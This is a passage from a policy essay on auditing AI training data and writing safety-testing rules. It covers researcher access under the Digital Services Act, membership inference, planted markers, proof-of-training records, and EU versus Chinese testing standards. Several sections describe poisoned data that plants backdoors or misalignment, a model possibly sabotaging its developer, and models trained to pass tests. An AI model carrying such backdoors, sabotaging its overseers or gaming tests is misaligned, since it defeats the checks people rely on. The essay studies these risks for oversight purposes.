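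*First research requests to access Big Tech data are under review* (Brandstätter, 2026) reports that a Commission official was more hopeful in May, pointing to better guidance and to researchers helping one another. Missing guidance probably did cause some of the early trouble, since Goanta and Iamnitchi applied before much of it existed. But Weller's list of conditions is still long, including international security standards, an assessment of the risks to personal data and a separate application for every platform.

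So far the delay has come from public authorities. No applications had been approved by mid-September, so no company had yet had to object to a reasoned request, and nobody had tried out a secure environment under the scheme. Article 40 is well designed, but its later steps remain untested. A legislator who copies it should give the vetting body enough staff, publish a model application, and let applicants replace a faulty document without starting again. Spreading the work would also help, since most of it now falls on one regulator in Dublin.

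### A request to inspect Larkmoor's chats

Suppose the EU extended this procedure to training data and put the AI Office in charge of vetting. Larkmoor would have to publish a catalogue of its data. The catalogue would list the 46.7 million customer chats left after a filter removed those with personal information. Hanne Verbeke, an invented privacy researcher in Ghent, wants to know how many patients' names the filter missed.

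She applies for access to the chats, the language of each chat, and a record of what the filter deleted. She leaves out the web crawl and the medical journals because she doesn't need them. Her university's data protection officer helps her assess the risks, since EU law gives health information special protection.

The AI Office asks Verbeke why she can't rely on the 2,000 chats that Larkmoor's staff read. She replies that only 1% of the chats are in Turkish, so that sample would have included about 20 of them, far too few to show whether the filter works in Turkish. The AI Office accepts this and asks Larkmoor for six months of access in a secure environment run by a national statistics office.

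Larkmoor objects that the filter's code is a trade secret and that its contracts with hospitals require confidentiality. The AI Office lets Larkmoor withhold the code, because Verbeke only needs to see what the filter did, and has Larkmoor replace the hospitals' names with numbers. Larkmoor also proposes to run the searches itself, but the AI Office refuses.

Verbeke's team reads 5,000 randomly chosen Turkish chats and 10,000 others. Patients' names appear in 300 of the Turkish chats, or 6%, and in 65 of the others, or 0.65%. These rates suggest that names remain in about 28,000 Turkish chats and 300,000 others. She then searches for the cause, which nobody could have specified in the application. The filter looks for names on a list and often misses them in Turkish, which adds endings to names.

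Before the researcher's tables leave the controlled environment, an employee of the statistics office checks that they don't reveal anyone's identity. He removes a row describing a single patient with a rare disease at a hospital identified only by number, because a local doctor could guess who the patient was.

Larkmoor gets 30 days' notice of the findings but no right to change them. Stanford's handling of LAION-5B shows why notice is useful. LAION complained that it learned of the abuse images in its dataset from a journalist, one day before the report came out, although Stanford had known for weeks or months. Notice lets Larkmoor repair the filter and clean the chats before it trains another model, but its current model has already learned from those chats.

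Verbeke publishes her figures, her method and the fault in the filter, but no chats. Developers need to take similar care when they correct published data. If LAION had deleted only the abuse links, anyone could have compared the old and new versions to get a list of those links. Instead, it removed about 65 million entries, which hid the 2,236 matches among ordinary pictures.

Even in a well-run inspection, Verbeke has to trust Larkmoor to have put all its chats in the environment, because she can't check this from inside it.

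### What the law allows now

Verbeke has no such right today. Under Article 74 of the AI Act, national market surveillance authorities can get full access, including remotely, to the datasets behind high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants. This includes training data, but only as far as they need it for their work. Authorities have made little use of this power because the Act's main duties for high-risk systems have not begun to apply.

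The Act is weaker on general-purpose models. Open Future's *AI Act fails to set meaningful dataset transparency standards* (2024) pointed out, shortly before the Act became law, that nothing in the text encouraged developers to open their training datasets. The final version is much the same. The AI Office can demand technical documentation and further information, and it can test a model, but it lacks the express right to full training data that national authorities have for high-risk systems. The Act gives researchers no right to the training data of either general-purpose models or high-risk systems.

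Researchers may soon have a legal way to request data about how one company, OpenAI, trains its model. On 31 August 2026, the European Commission announced that ChatGPT counts as a very large search engine (*Commission designates ChatGPT, Reddit, Roblox under Digital Services Act*), which brings it under Article 40 of the Act from January 2027. Vermeulen and Lemoine argue that OpenAI's choices about its model, from training data to the ranking of results, affect the information that millions of people see. If so, those choices belong in OpenAI's assessment of systemic risks, and vetted researchers could request data about them.

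OpenAI would have good grounds to resist a request for the training data itself. ChatGPT qualified because of its search function, which is only part of the product. The Commission's regulation lists many examples of data that researchers can request, and training data isn't among them, though the regulation states that the list may change. *Regulating a floating signifier* (Annabell, 2026) finds that neither the Digital Services Act nor the regulation defines "data", and that platforms interpret it narrowly as anonymous, ready-made statistics. Even if every deadline were met, a request made in January and contested at every stage would take until about September 2027.

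Most other proposals cover different people or different data. In the United States, the TRAIN Act, which Senator Peter Welch reintroduced in July 2025, would let copyright owners demand training records from a developer if they believe in good faith that it has used their work. A privacy researcher like Verbeke could not use it. In Britain, Boutopoulou works for a publicly funded taskforce on researchers' access to data, which focuses on social media.

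### Inspection by court order

Copyright owners' lawyers and their experts have probably seen more of closed developers' training data than any other outsiders. In an American lawsuit, each side must give the other relevant evidence. When that evidence is a huge confidential dataset, the two sides agree on conditions for access or a judge imposes them.

In 2024 OpenAI agreed to let experts for a group of authors inspect its data in a secured room at its San Francisco office. They had to sign a confidentiality agreement, leave their phones and cameras outside, and use a computer without an internet connection. They could take notes but not copy the data into them.

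The *New York Times* and other newspapers used two virtual machines, a form of remote environment, to search OpenAI's data for their articles. In November 2024, after their side had spent more than 150 hours searching, OpenAI's engineers erased the results from one of the machines, apparently by accident. OpenAI recovered much of the material, but without the folder structure and file names that made it useful. The loss is a good reason to have someone other than the developer run a secure environment, and to keep backups.

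Evidence from lawsuits can have large effects. In June 2025 Judge William Alsup found that Anthropic had downloaded more than seven million pirated copies of books, a fact that no public summary would have revealed. Later that year the company agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle the authors' claims.

But a lawsuit is a poor substitute for a right of access. Only people with a claim and enough money to pursue it can sue. The experts can look only for what matters to the case, so they would have no reason to count patients' names. They usually have to keep their findings secret unless these appear in a public filing or a judgment, and a settlement can end the inspection before that happens.

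### Objections to researcher access

Platforms fought Article 40 by arguing that academics would be careless with sensitive data. Weller said that the same companies regularly sell such data. That is a fair criticism of their motives, but it doesn't address the privacy concern, and training data may be more sensitive than social media posts.

A patient who described her symptoms to Larkmoor's chatbot never agreed to let a stranger in Ghent read them. The usual safeguard is to remove names and other identifying details before researchers see the data. This often fails with free text, because a rare disease, an age and a small town can be enough to identify someone. Removing such details would also have made Verbeke's project impossible, because she was looking for them. A secure environment and a check on results limit the harm, but researchers still read what patients wrote.

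Copyright owners may object to another copy of their work. Researchers can avoid making one by analysing the developer's copy where it is, and EU law already lets research organisations mine text and data to which they have lawful access. It's doubtful whether that covers a dataset the developer pirated. Developers worry that an author could use a researcher's findings to sue them. A law could keep the findings out of court, but it would protect developers from people they may have wronged.

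The case for secrecy is strongest for how a developer filters and mixes its data, the kind of information xAI is trying to protect in its challenge to California's summary law. Under Article 40, a researcher must be free of commercial interests, and the coordinator can require a confidentiality agreement. But AI companies want to hire people who can analyse trillions of tokens. Verbeke could join a competitor next year, and she can't forget which mixture of data worked. Banning such jobs for two years would reduce the risk, but it would discourage many of the younger scientists who would do most of the work.

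Stanford's method offers a model for handling hazardous material. PhotoDNA matched the images, and only the Canadian centre's staff looked at the results. But the method depends on lists of known images, and LAION had access to 16.2 million fingerprints that child protection groups had collected over years. Nobody has published a comparable list for text that would help someone make a biological weapon, and such a list might itself be a useful guide for them. A small group of experts with security clearance could inspect this part of the data, but few people have both the clearance and the skills.

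A visitor could steal a patient's medical history with a single photograph, but could not realistically copy the whole dataset that way. Larkmoor's 15 trillion tokens are about 11 trillion words, and photographing a screen of 500 words every five seconds, day and night, would take around 3,600 years. To steal the whole dataset, a thief would have to break into the server, and logs may reveal the break-in only after the data has gone. If the data stays with Larkmoor, researchers' accounts add a few more ways in, while a copy at the regulator gives thieves a second server to attack.

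## Checking a developer's claims about its training data

Like Verbeke, a regulator reading a public summary has to take the developer's word for what went into the model unless it can find independent evidence. It can look for that evidence in the finished model, which predicts text it was trained on slightly better than it otherwise would, or in records the developer made during training.

### Testing for a single document

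Researchers call the documents in a model's training data its members, and the test for finding them membership inference. The tester takes four steps:

1. Run the document through the model and note the probability it gave to each token that actually came next.
2. Take the logarithm of each probability and average them.
3. Do the same with a reference model that never trained on the document, and subtract the second average from the first.
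4. Call the document a member if the difference is above a chosen threshold.

The third step corrects for text that any model can easily predict, such as a standard software licence, which would score well in step 2 even if the model had never trained on it. The tester also needs the token probabilities. Anyone can compute these from open weights, but the developer of a closed model may not supply them.

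Two numbers describe how well such a test works. The AUC is the probability that a randomly chosen member scores higher than a randomly chosen non-member, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The second is the share of members the test flags when its threshold is set to flag only 1% of non-members. Anyone accusing a developer needs the second number, because a test can have a respectable AUC and still identify almost no documents with confidence.

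### Why early tests looked better than they were

To measure how well a test identifies training data, researchers need some documents that they know were in the training data and others that they know were not. Developers rarely disclose which documents they used, so researchers often relied on dates. They treated Wikipedia pages from before the model's data cutoff as part of the training data and newer pages as outside it. A test could then succeed by recognising newer subjects, even if it could not detect whether a page was in the training data.

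*LLM Dataset Inference* (2024) exposed the problem by comparing older and newer Wikipedia pages. Neither set had been in the training data, but a leading test still separated them. *Blind Baselines Beat Membership Inference Attacks for Foundation Models* (2024) told supposed members from non-members without querying the model. *SoK* (2024), a review of the field, trained a simple classifier on the words in each document and found this flaw, often severe, in every released benchmark whose non-members were collected later.

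Someone complaining to a regulator could easily make the same mistake. A newspaper's expert who compared last year's articles with this month's might conclude that the model was trained on the older ones, whether or not it was.

### What the strongest tests achieve

In *Exploring the limits of strong membership inference attacks on large language models*, Hayes, Shumailov and Cooper (2025) scaled up one of the most powerful tests to models with up to 1 billion parameters. The test requires training many reference models. It worked, but its AUC stayed below 0.7 in practical settings.

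Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026), in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*, ran a randomised experiment so that they would know which documents were in the training data. They used OLMo 2 1B, an open model from Ai2, because Ai2 had published its data, the order of that data and its checkpoints (copies of the weights saved during training). The researchers assembled 7,814 pairs of documents, matched by source, length and difficulty, and chose one of each pair at random to insert. They then reran the last 50 billion tokens of the model's main training with the chosen documents in place of some of the original data. As a reference, they used Ai2's own run, which was identical except for those substitutions.

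A single training pass over a new document made each of its tokens about 2% more likely on average. The effect was clear across thousands of pairs, but it varied so much between documents that it was nearly useless for determining whether any single document had been in the training data. The AUC was 0.767, and the test identified 3.8% of the training documents while wrongly flagging 1% of the others. Tests without a reference model did little better than chance.

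The test's detection rate varied widely by type of document. With a separate threshold for each source, it detected 52% of posts from the question-and-answer site Stack Exchange but only 5.5% of full scientific papers. Repeated papers were easier to detect. The test caught about 6% of papers that appeared once in the training data and 79% of those that appeared eight times, although these figures are rough because there were only about 100 pairs at each higher level of repetition. Later training to make the model a helpful assistant left 89% of the average effect in place, so a developer can't count on such training to remove the evidence.

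These results come from close to ideal conditions. No outsider would have a reference model that differed from Larkmoor's only in the disputed documents, and training one for a 70-billion-parameter model would cost about as much as training the original. Larkmoor's model is also 70 times the size of the largest models in these studies, so its rates could be quite different.

### How often a flag is right

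The chance that a flagged document was in the training data depends partly on what share of the tested documents were in it. If that share is small, many flags can be wrong even if the test rarely flags documents from outside the training data.

Suppose a test catches 10% of members and wrongly flags 1% of non-members. If 5,000 of 10,000 candidates are members, it flags 500 members and 50 non-members, so 91% of its flags are right. If only 500 are members, it flags 50 members and 95 non-members, so about 34% of its flags are right.

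| Share of candidates that are members | Flags that are right: test catching 10% | Flags that are right: test catching 3.8% |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 91% | 79% |
| 5% | 34% | 17% |
| 0.2% | 2% | 0.8% |

The last column uses the catch rate that Banaei and colleagues measured. If a regulator screened random web pages with their test, most of its accusations could easily be false. It would do better to test pages from a site that Larkmoor's crawler had visited every week, since many of those pages were probably in the training data.

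A negative result is even weaker evidence. In the first example, the test leaves 9,450 documents unflagged, and 4,500 of them are members. If a developer cited a negative result as proof that it had not trained on a document, that result would have lowered the probability of membership only from 50% to 48%.

### Testing a whole collection

A newspaper usually wants to know whether a developer used its archive, which is easier to establish than whether the developer used a particular article. Dataset inference tests for this by combining weak evidence from many documents. Each article's score is noisy, but averaging the scores cancels out much of the noise.

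For matched pairs, the approximate number needed is

pairs ≈ (2.49 ÷ d)²

where d is the average difference in score between a member and its partner, divided by the spread of those differences. The 2.49 gives the test an 80% chance of detecting real training and a 5% chance of a false alarm. In the OLMo experiment d was 0.71, which gives 12.3, or 13 pairs after rounding up. With a weaker reference, the checkpoint from just before the final 50 billion tokens, d fell to 0.27 and the test needed 87 pairs.

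A large newspaper could easily supply 87 articles, so a regulator might order Larkmoor to provide an earlier checkpoint for comparison. The comparison would reveal only what the model was trained on after that checkpoint. If Larkmoor had already trained on the archive by then, both versions would have learned from it and the difference between them would mostly disappear.

The other half of each pair is harder to find, because the newspaper would need comparable articles that it never published, such as drafts its editors dropped, and it may not have many. The articles need to be comparable because training on some scientific papers, for example, makes a model better at predicting all scientific papers, including ones it has never seen. When Banaei and colleagues compared 13 papers that were never in the training data with Stack Exchange posts, the test wrongly identified the papers as training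 data more than 99.9% of the time, and adding more papers would not have fixed this.

Some newer tests don't need token probabilities. *Blackbox Dataset Inference for LLM* (2025) compares the suspect model's answers with those of two groups of reference models, one trained on the disputed data and one not, and checks which group they resemble more. *Hey, That's My Data!* (2025) trains the suspect model a little further on the disputed data and measures how much its answers change. They change more if the model had already trained on that data. The second test works on closed models only if the developer sells further training as a service or a regulator requires the developer to cooperate.

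### Planting markers in advance

Someone who hasn't yet published a text can plant a marker in it, which avoids the problem of finding comparable text that the model wasn't trained on. *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained* (2024) explains why the marker should be random. A publisher could generate 1,000 meaningless strings, pick one at random, hide it in the code of its web pages where only crawlers will read it, and keep the other 999 secret. When a new model comes out, the publisher checks how well it predicts each string. Because the planted string was picked at random, it has only a 1% chance of ranking in the top ten if the model never trained on those pages.

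This is much better evidence than an ordinary membership test, because the unused strings are known to be absent from the training data and the publisher knows the exact false alarm rate. But it works only if the model memorises the marker. *Copyright Traps for Large Language Models* (2024) tested planted text in a 1.3-billion-parameter model trained on 3 trillion tokens. Passages of under 50 tokens did not improve detection even when repeated 100 times, but longer passages repeated up to 1,000 times did. *Proving membership in LLM pretraining data via data watermarks* (2024) found that markers become harder to detect as datasets grow, unless the model grows too, and confirmed that the method can work on a model with 176 billion parameters.

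Developers routinely delete repeated text, which would remove most copies of a marker. *The Mosaic Memory of Large Language Models* (2024) avoids this by using copies that differ slightly from one another, though it notes that a developer looking specifically for markers could still remove them. Rewording the text can also destroy a marker. *Subtle Injection for Ground-truth Inference of LLM Training Data* (2026) reports an AUC above 0.86 even after full paraphrasing, because some of its markers influence the topic as well as the wording.

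A regulator could use the same idea to check whether Larkmoor honours opt-outs. The regulator's staff could open accounts, opt out of training, paste random strings into their chats and look for them in the next model. They would probably need hundreds of accounts to get enough repetitions. These markers can't be used to check data Larkmoor collected before they were planted, including the two years of chats already in its model.

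### Fixing the dataset before training

Auditors can use records to settle questions that they can't settle by examining the model, if the developer makes the records early enough. The simplest record is a cryptographic hash, a short code that a program calculates from a file. Changing one letter of the file produces a completely different code, and nobody can feasibly construct another file with the same code.

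Larkmoor could compute a short code, or fingerprint, for each of its 46.7 million chats, then repeatedly combine the codes in pairs until only one remained. It would deposit that final code with the AI Office before training. To prove later that a particular chat was in the collection, it would need to supply only 26 other codes, which total less than a kilobyte. Verbeke could recalculate the final code from the files in her secure environment. If it matched the deposited code, she would know that Larkmoor hadn't removed or altered any chats since the deposit.

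Drafters could add this code to the documentation rules with almost no burden on developers. The deadline matters more than the format, because a developer that waited until an inspection could delete embarrassing files before fingerprinting the rest.

The fingerprint shows which data Larkmoor set aside for training, but not whether it used all of that data and nothing else. *Reclaiming the Digital Commons* (2023) describes how a developer could cheat simply by training first on a secret dataset and then on the declared one. To address this, the paper proposes also checking the model's starting weights and a series of checkpoints.

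*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) developed this into a fuller scheme called proof of training data. The dataset's fingerprint determines both the random starting weights and the order in which the model receives the data. If the developer later claims to have used a dataset that differs by even one letter, the order no longer fits the checkpoints. Models briefly memorise what they have just trained on, so the checker can test the fit by seeing whether each checkpoint predicts the latest batch of data unusually well, as it should. In experiments with small models, these checks used about 1.3% of the original training compute, plus the compute needed to repeat any suspicious stretches of training.

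The scheme can't reliably detect small additions to the training data, such as a few pirated books or examples that plant a backdoor (a hidden behaviour that appears only when the model receives a particular trigger). It also doesn't suit reinforcement learning, where the model generates much of its data during training, so that data can't be fingerprinted in advance.

### Recording every step of a training run

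Liu and Sharma (2026), in *Training Witnesses*, get closer to a complete record. If Larkmoor used their protocol, it would work like this:

1. Larkmoor registers its starting weights, a fingerprint of its training program and a number valid for one run. The number stops it from training repeatedly and submitting the record that happened to escape detection.
2. At each training step, recording software on Larkmoor's machines fingerprints the weights, the batch of data and the updated weights. To save time, it uses a compressed version of the weights.
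3. After fixing those entries, the software draws a random number to decide whether to check the step. It selects about one step in 100, repeats it and compares the results.
4. The software signs each entry and links it to the one before, so nobody can delete or change an entry without breaking the chain.
5. The AI Office checks the chain and confirms that the released weights match it. It can then search the record for a passage, because the software also fingerprinted short stretches of the text.

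For a model with 2 billion parameters, this made training take up to 19% longer and use up to 11% more memory. A 60-day run would last up to about 71 days. Liu and Sharma didn't test larger models, so the overhead for Larkmoor's 70 billion parameters is unknown. In their tests, the checks almost always exposed hidden data in amounts that earlier research had found sufficient to poison a model.

But they spread the hidden data evenly through the run, and a cheating developer could concentrate it. If Larkmoor lied about k steps and the software checked 1% of steps, Larkmoor's chance of escaping detection would be 0.99^k, which is 5% for 300 steps but 90% for ten. At 4 million tokens a step, ten steps could hold 40 million tokens, or roughly 300 books. Checking 10% of steps would cut the ten-step chance to 35%, but would require repeating much more work.

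Larkmoor could also hide data by rewording or translating it, since the search finds only exact passages. The record also can't show where a text came from, because a licensed journal article and a pirated copy with the same words have the same fingerprint. The AI Office would still need to see the contract.

Liu and Sharma's biggest assumption is that the developer can't copy, forge or alter the recording software, which runs on the developer's own machines. They disguise its code to prevent this. The assumption seems reasonable for a university laboratory that wants to show its results are honest, but it is a lot to assume about a company with hundreds of skilled engineers and billions of dollars at stake. If such a company got around these protections, perhaps only a whistleblower would reveal it.

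### Proof without disclosure

Choi and colleagues' method requires the developer to show the checker its data, weights and code. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) proposes that the regulator hold only fingerprints of these files at first. The developer would later load the files onto secure computers that both sides trust, and these computers would run the checks and release only the results.

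Zero-knowledge proofs could remove even that step. They show that a calculation was done correctly without revealing the private data in it. *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) describes a system in which a developer locks in its dataset and weights, proves that the dataset produced the weights, and then answers auditors' questions about either with further proofs.

The obstacle is the time it takes to generate a proof. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (Xia, Xu and Wang, 2026) reports that proving a single step of a light form of fine-tuning takes two to four minutes on a data-centre chip for models with 3 to 13 billion parameters, about 1,000 times as long as the step itself. At that rate, proving a 60-day training run would take about 164 years on the same hardware.

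*zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) avoids most of this computation by proving something narrower. The developer locks in its finished weights, an auditor then chooses some text, and the developer proves how well those weights predict it. For a 13-billion-parameter model, proving the main operations took 131 seconds. The method doesn't show which data the model trained on, although the paper's title refers to a proof of training. It could still make membership tests on closed models more trustworthy, because Larkmoor could not secretly substitute a different model when the AI Office asked for its token probabilities.

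### Clean data and unsafe models

Even a perfect record of the training data would not show that the model is safe. In research at Anthropic, Balcells Obeso, Qi and colleagues found that data can pass a safety screen and still make a model misaligned (*Automated Subtle Emergent Misalignment Research*, 2026). According to *Homeopathic Learning* (2026), adding clean examples to poisoned data can strengthen a hidden backdoor. Anthropic has also reported that a model can pick up traits from another model's output, even when the text seems unrelated to those traits, provided both started from the same base model.

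An inspector who read every document in Larkmoor's dataset might therefore find nothing wrong and approve a dangerous model. For synthetic data, knowing which model wrote the text may be more useful than reading it. A regulator shouldn't accept a clean dataset as a substitute for testing the model, but a verified dataset makes a bad test result easier to investigate. If Larkmoor's model had a backdoor, investigators could search its actual training data for the cause, and Larkmoor could not have altered the files first.

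## Writing a testing requirement

A law that required Larkmoor only to "test its model for safety" could be satisfied by asking the model twenty easy questions and filing the answers. A useful requirement must specify seven things: the harm, the test, when it takes place, how hard the testers try, the passing threshold, what follows a failure, and who receives the results. Drafters should address them in roughly that order, because nobody can choose a good test before naming the harm.

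### Seven decisions

Describing the harm as an event makes it easier to test. "Cyber risk" is too broad, but a tester can build a test for "a criminal with ordinary computer skills uses the model to shut down a hospital's network." The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the part of the EU's Code of Practice that covers systemic-risk models, takes a similar approach. It names four risks that every signatory must assess: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents; loss of human control over a model; large-scale cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. The developer then writes scenarios for how each could happen.

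A test should resemble the harmful event as closely as money and safety allow. A quiz about hacking is cheap, but a model may know how a break-in works and still fail to carry one out. Having the model attack a simulated hospital network shows whether it can. An uplift study, which compares people who have the model with people who don't, shows how much the model would help a criminal. A guide from NAAIMES (2026), a network of government AI testing bodies, covers automated tests, in which another AI model often grades the answers. These tests are cheap to repeat, but the grader can be wrong. If 16% of a model's answers are harmful and the grader misses half of them, the model will appear to fail only 8% of the time. The Code also requires open-ended testing, since a fixed test finds only the problems its designers thought of.

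Developers can test a model during training, before their own staff use it, before release, and after changes. The Code requires light tests at points the developer chooses, such as when training reaches a certain amount of compute, and a full assessment before release. A developer could therefore use a model to write its own code for months after only the light tests. Drafters who worry about a model sabotaging its developer should require full tests before internal use. They should also list the changes that require a retest, as with updates to documentation. The Code's examples include further training, new tools and more compute per answer.

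The Code requires testers to at least match the elicitation effort of the people likely to misuse the model, who could be anyone from a teenager to a foreign army. The same chapter is more specific about the outsiders from whom developers must protect their model weights, who include groups comparable to ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million. A drafter could use that description in a testing requirement.

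The rule should also specify how many attempts a model gets at each task. The Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares eight developers' practices with the Code. It mentions results reported as "pass@5", which counts a task as solved if any of five attempts succeeds. A model that solves each task in 20% of attempts would score about 67% on this measure.

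A high score on a test of dangerous abilities is a bad result, so the rule should set an upper limit below the level at which the harm becomes realistic. The gap between the two is the safety margin. Under the Code, the margin has to allow for improvements after the test, abilities the testers missed, and safeguards that fail. For example, if experts think a model must complete all 20 steps of the hospital attack to be dangerous, the rule might require action once it completes ten.

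If failing a test has no consequence, a testing rule only adds disclosure, at a high cost. Signatories of the Code commit not to proceed with a model whose risks they find unacceptable. They must withhold, restrict or withdraw it as necessary, add safeguards, and assess it again.

The results should go to someone who can question them, with enough raw material to do so. The Code requires developers to send the AI Office a Model Report with all relevant test results, an account of the elicitation, and at least five randomly chosen samples of inputs and outputs from each test. Five samples can easily miss a problem. If a software fault spoiled one run in ten, five samples would include a spoiled run only 41% of the time, while 30 would include one 96% of the time. The AI Office can ask for more samples. Developers may submit the full report up to 15 business days after release if they have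 sent an interim version and the AI Office considers them to be acting in good faith.

A clause for the hospital scenario might read:

> The developer shall run the model 30 times against a simulated hospital network not used in its training. It shall do this before its staff use the model, before release, and before releasing a version with further training, new tools or more computing per answer. It shall test the version with the fewest safeguards, using the tools and help that a criminal group could buy for €1 million. If the model completes 10 of the attack's 20 steps in any run, the developer shall not use or release it until new safeguards have withstood the same attack. The developer shall send the regulator records of all runs 20 working days before release.

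This clause covers one harm. A regulator would need a similar clause for each of the others, and would have to rebuild the simulated network as real networks change.

### One developer under two designs

China specifies much of its testing requirement in numbers. The State Administration for Market Regulation's *Basic Safety Requirements for Generative Artificial Intelligence Services* (2025), a national standard that took effect on 1 November 2025, is aimed mainly at public services that can shape opinion or mobilise people. The EU's Code sets out a process and leaves most of the tests and limits to the developer. Suppose Larkmoor has signed the Code and wants to offer its 400-billion-parameter model as a chatbot in both places.

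| Decision | China's standard | EU Code of Practice |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | 31 types of unacceptable content | Four named risks, plus others the developer identifies |
| Test | Question banks of a set size | Developer's choice, at the state of the art |
| Timing | For official registration, and after important updates | Light tests along the way; full assessment before release and after major changes |
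| Elicitation | No separate standard | At least what likely misusers could manage |
| Pass line | 90% of answers acceptable, plus limits on refusals | Developer's own risk tiers, with a safety margin |
| After a failure | The model does not comply | No release until the developer finds the risk acceptable |
| Results | Records for assessors to review | Model Report to the AI Office |

Larkmoor would start by building question banks for China. The main one needs at least 2,000 questions covering all 31 types of content, which range from calls to overthrow the socialist system to age discrimination and leaked trade secrets. Assessors ask the model at least 1,000 of these questions and judge its answers before any filter removes the worst ones, so the 90% threshold is stricter than it looks.

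Two more banks hold at least 500 questions each. When tested on 300 questions from each bank, the model must refuse at least 95% of those from the first and no more than 5% of those from the second. The second bank includes questions about China's political system, history and heroes, so a developer can't pass by making its model refuse every question on a sensitive topic. Other countries could pair questions to refuse with questions to answer in any test of refusals.

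Larkmoor would also have to check its training data. It couldn't use any source in which more than 5% of a sample was illegal or harmful. People would then review 4,000 random items for each type of data, such as text or images, and at least 96% would have to be acceptable. Software would check a tenth of the data, about 1.5 trillion tokens, and at least 98% of that would have to be acceptable. Including the chatbot's answers, people would have to judge at least 5,600 items by hand. At three minutes each, this would take 280 hours, a modest burden for a company that can train such a model.

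The standard is far stricter about consent than about illegal or harmful text. It allows up to 4% of such text in the other sample, but assessors can also sample 1,000 of the customer chats used in training, and every one must have a record of the user's authorisation. Even if Larkmoor had records for 99.9% of its chats, it would fail 63% of the time.

The detailed test methods are in an appendix marked "for reference", although the 90% threshold is also in the main text. CSET, which translated the standard, says it is unclear how far China can enforce the stricter measures in a competitive, fast-moving industry.

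The EU would require a safety framework and tests for the four named risks, rather than 2,000 questions. Larkmoor would have to complete the framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission and at least two weeks before release. In it, Larkmoor would define measurable risk tiers, including at least one that the model hasn't reached, and estimate when a future model would go beyond the highest tier reached so far. Larkmoor would then run the tests and normally bring in outside evaluators as well. The Code treats 20 business days as an appropriate minimum for most tests, so Larkmoor could not start selling access next week as planned. As a small company, it could write a less detailed report and ask the AI Office for help.

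How demanding the testing requirement is depends on what Larkmoor puts in its framework. METR (2025), a non-profit that tests advanced models, published a sample framework based on the Code. Its outline includes specific trigger points, state-of-the-art elicitation and "appropriate safety margins". If Larkmoor adopted all of that language without adding figures, it would be promising very little.

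The two assessments test for such different things that Larkmoor could easily pass one and fail the other. Its model might answer the Chinese questions perfectly and still be able to shut down a hospital, because those questions don't measure whether it can carry out an attack. Precise numbers also don't show that a harm is worth testing for. The first group of Chinese content types concerns "socialist core values", so some of the numbers measure how well a model censors itself.

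### What a pass proves

Suppose Larkmoor's model correctly refuses all 300 questions that it should refuse. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − p)^300. The highest rate that still gives a 5% chance of a perfect score is

p = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.0099

A perfect score on about 300 trials still allows a true failure rate as high as about 1%, at 95% confidence. This upper limit is roughly three divided by the number of trials. To show that failures happen less than once in 10,000 questions, testers would need about 30,000 trials without a failure.

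When some trials fail, the usual margin of error is

margin ≈ 1.96 × √(pass rate × failure rate ÷ sample size)

For a 96% pass rate on 4,000 training items, this gives 1.96 × √(0.96 × 0.04 ÷ 4,000), or about 0.6 percentage points.

| Test | Result | Plausible true rate |
|---|---|---|
| 4,000 training items | 96% acceptable | 95.4% to 96.6% |
| 1,000 answers | 90% acceptable | 88.1% to 91.9% |
| 300 questions the model should refuse | 95% refused | 92.5% to 97.5% |
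| 300 questions the model should refuse | All refused | Up to 1% failures |
| 30 simulated attacks | No successes | Up to 9.5% successes |

The last row is the hospital test from the draft clause. Expensive tests are usually run only a few times, and even 30 failed attacks would be weak evidence that the model can't succeed. This is another reason to set the threshold at half the steps instead of at a complete attack.

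A model that gives acceptable answers exactly 90% of the time would pass the Chinese test about half the time, and one at 88% would pass about 3% of the time. But if Larkmoor could take the test 20 times with new questions each time, the weaker model would have about a 40% chance of passing at least once. A rule should count only the first attempt or make the developer report every attempt. It could also require at least 916 acceptable answers out of 1,000, which would show with about 95% confidence that the true rate is above 90%.

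These calculations hold only if the trials are a random sample of what the regulator wants to know about. The training data sample meets this condition because assessors draw it from the data itself, although a sample of 4,000 items would almost certainly have missed the abuse images in LAION-5B. But assessors draw the test questions from a bank that someone wrote, while real users write in slang, mix languages and spread a request over forty messages, so the 1% figure applies only to questions like those in the bank. If the 300 questions were ten ideas reworded 30 times each, they might provide little more information than ten trials, and a perfect score on ten trials is consistent with a failure rate as high as 26%.

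People who want to misuse a model also keep rewording their request after it refuses. If each new wording has a 1% chance of getting past a refusal, someone who tries 300 wordings has a 95% chance of succeeding at least once. A 95% refusal rate may be good enough for insults, but it would be far too low for instructions to make a nerve agent.

The Code calls the match between a test and real use "external validity" and suggests that developers document how the test environment differs from the real world. For the simulated hospital, Larkmoor might have to admit that no security staff were on duty and that the model faced no consequences for setting off alarms.

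### Outdated tests and models trained to pass

Critics object that a test written into law this year may be useless by next year. China's standard calls for developers to update their question banks at least once a month. The Code requires state-of-the-art tests and, in most cases, a new report every six months on a developer's most capable models. The framework must also include a tier that the model hasn't reached, so a model can't pass the top of the scale.

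Changing a test's questions makes its scores harder to compare. If a model scores 92% in June and 89% in July, it may have become worse or the questions may have become harder. Testers can find out which by giving both sets of questions to an older model that hasn't changed.

Developers can also train their models to pass. The Chinese standard suggests that they build a bank of risky questions, use it to improve the model and then test again. This is a sensible way to make a model safer, but testing it on the same questions can overstate how safe it is. Suppose Larkmoor trains its model on half of its 2,000 questions, and the model then gives acceptable answers to 99% of those and 85% of the rest. On a random sample from the whole bank, it would score about 92% and pass, but users with new questions would get acceptable answers only 85% of the time.

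The obvious remedy is for a regulator or outside tester to write the questions, publish a few examples and keep the rest secret. But testing a closed model usually requires sending the questions to the developer's servers. The Code therefore bars signatories from storing or analysing outside evaluators' test runs without permission. It also mentions canary strings, unusual markers placed in test files so that developers can find them and keep the files out of training data. Testers should retire questions after a few uses anyway, in case the developer has seen them.

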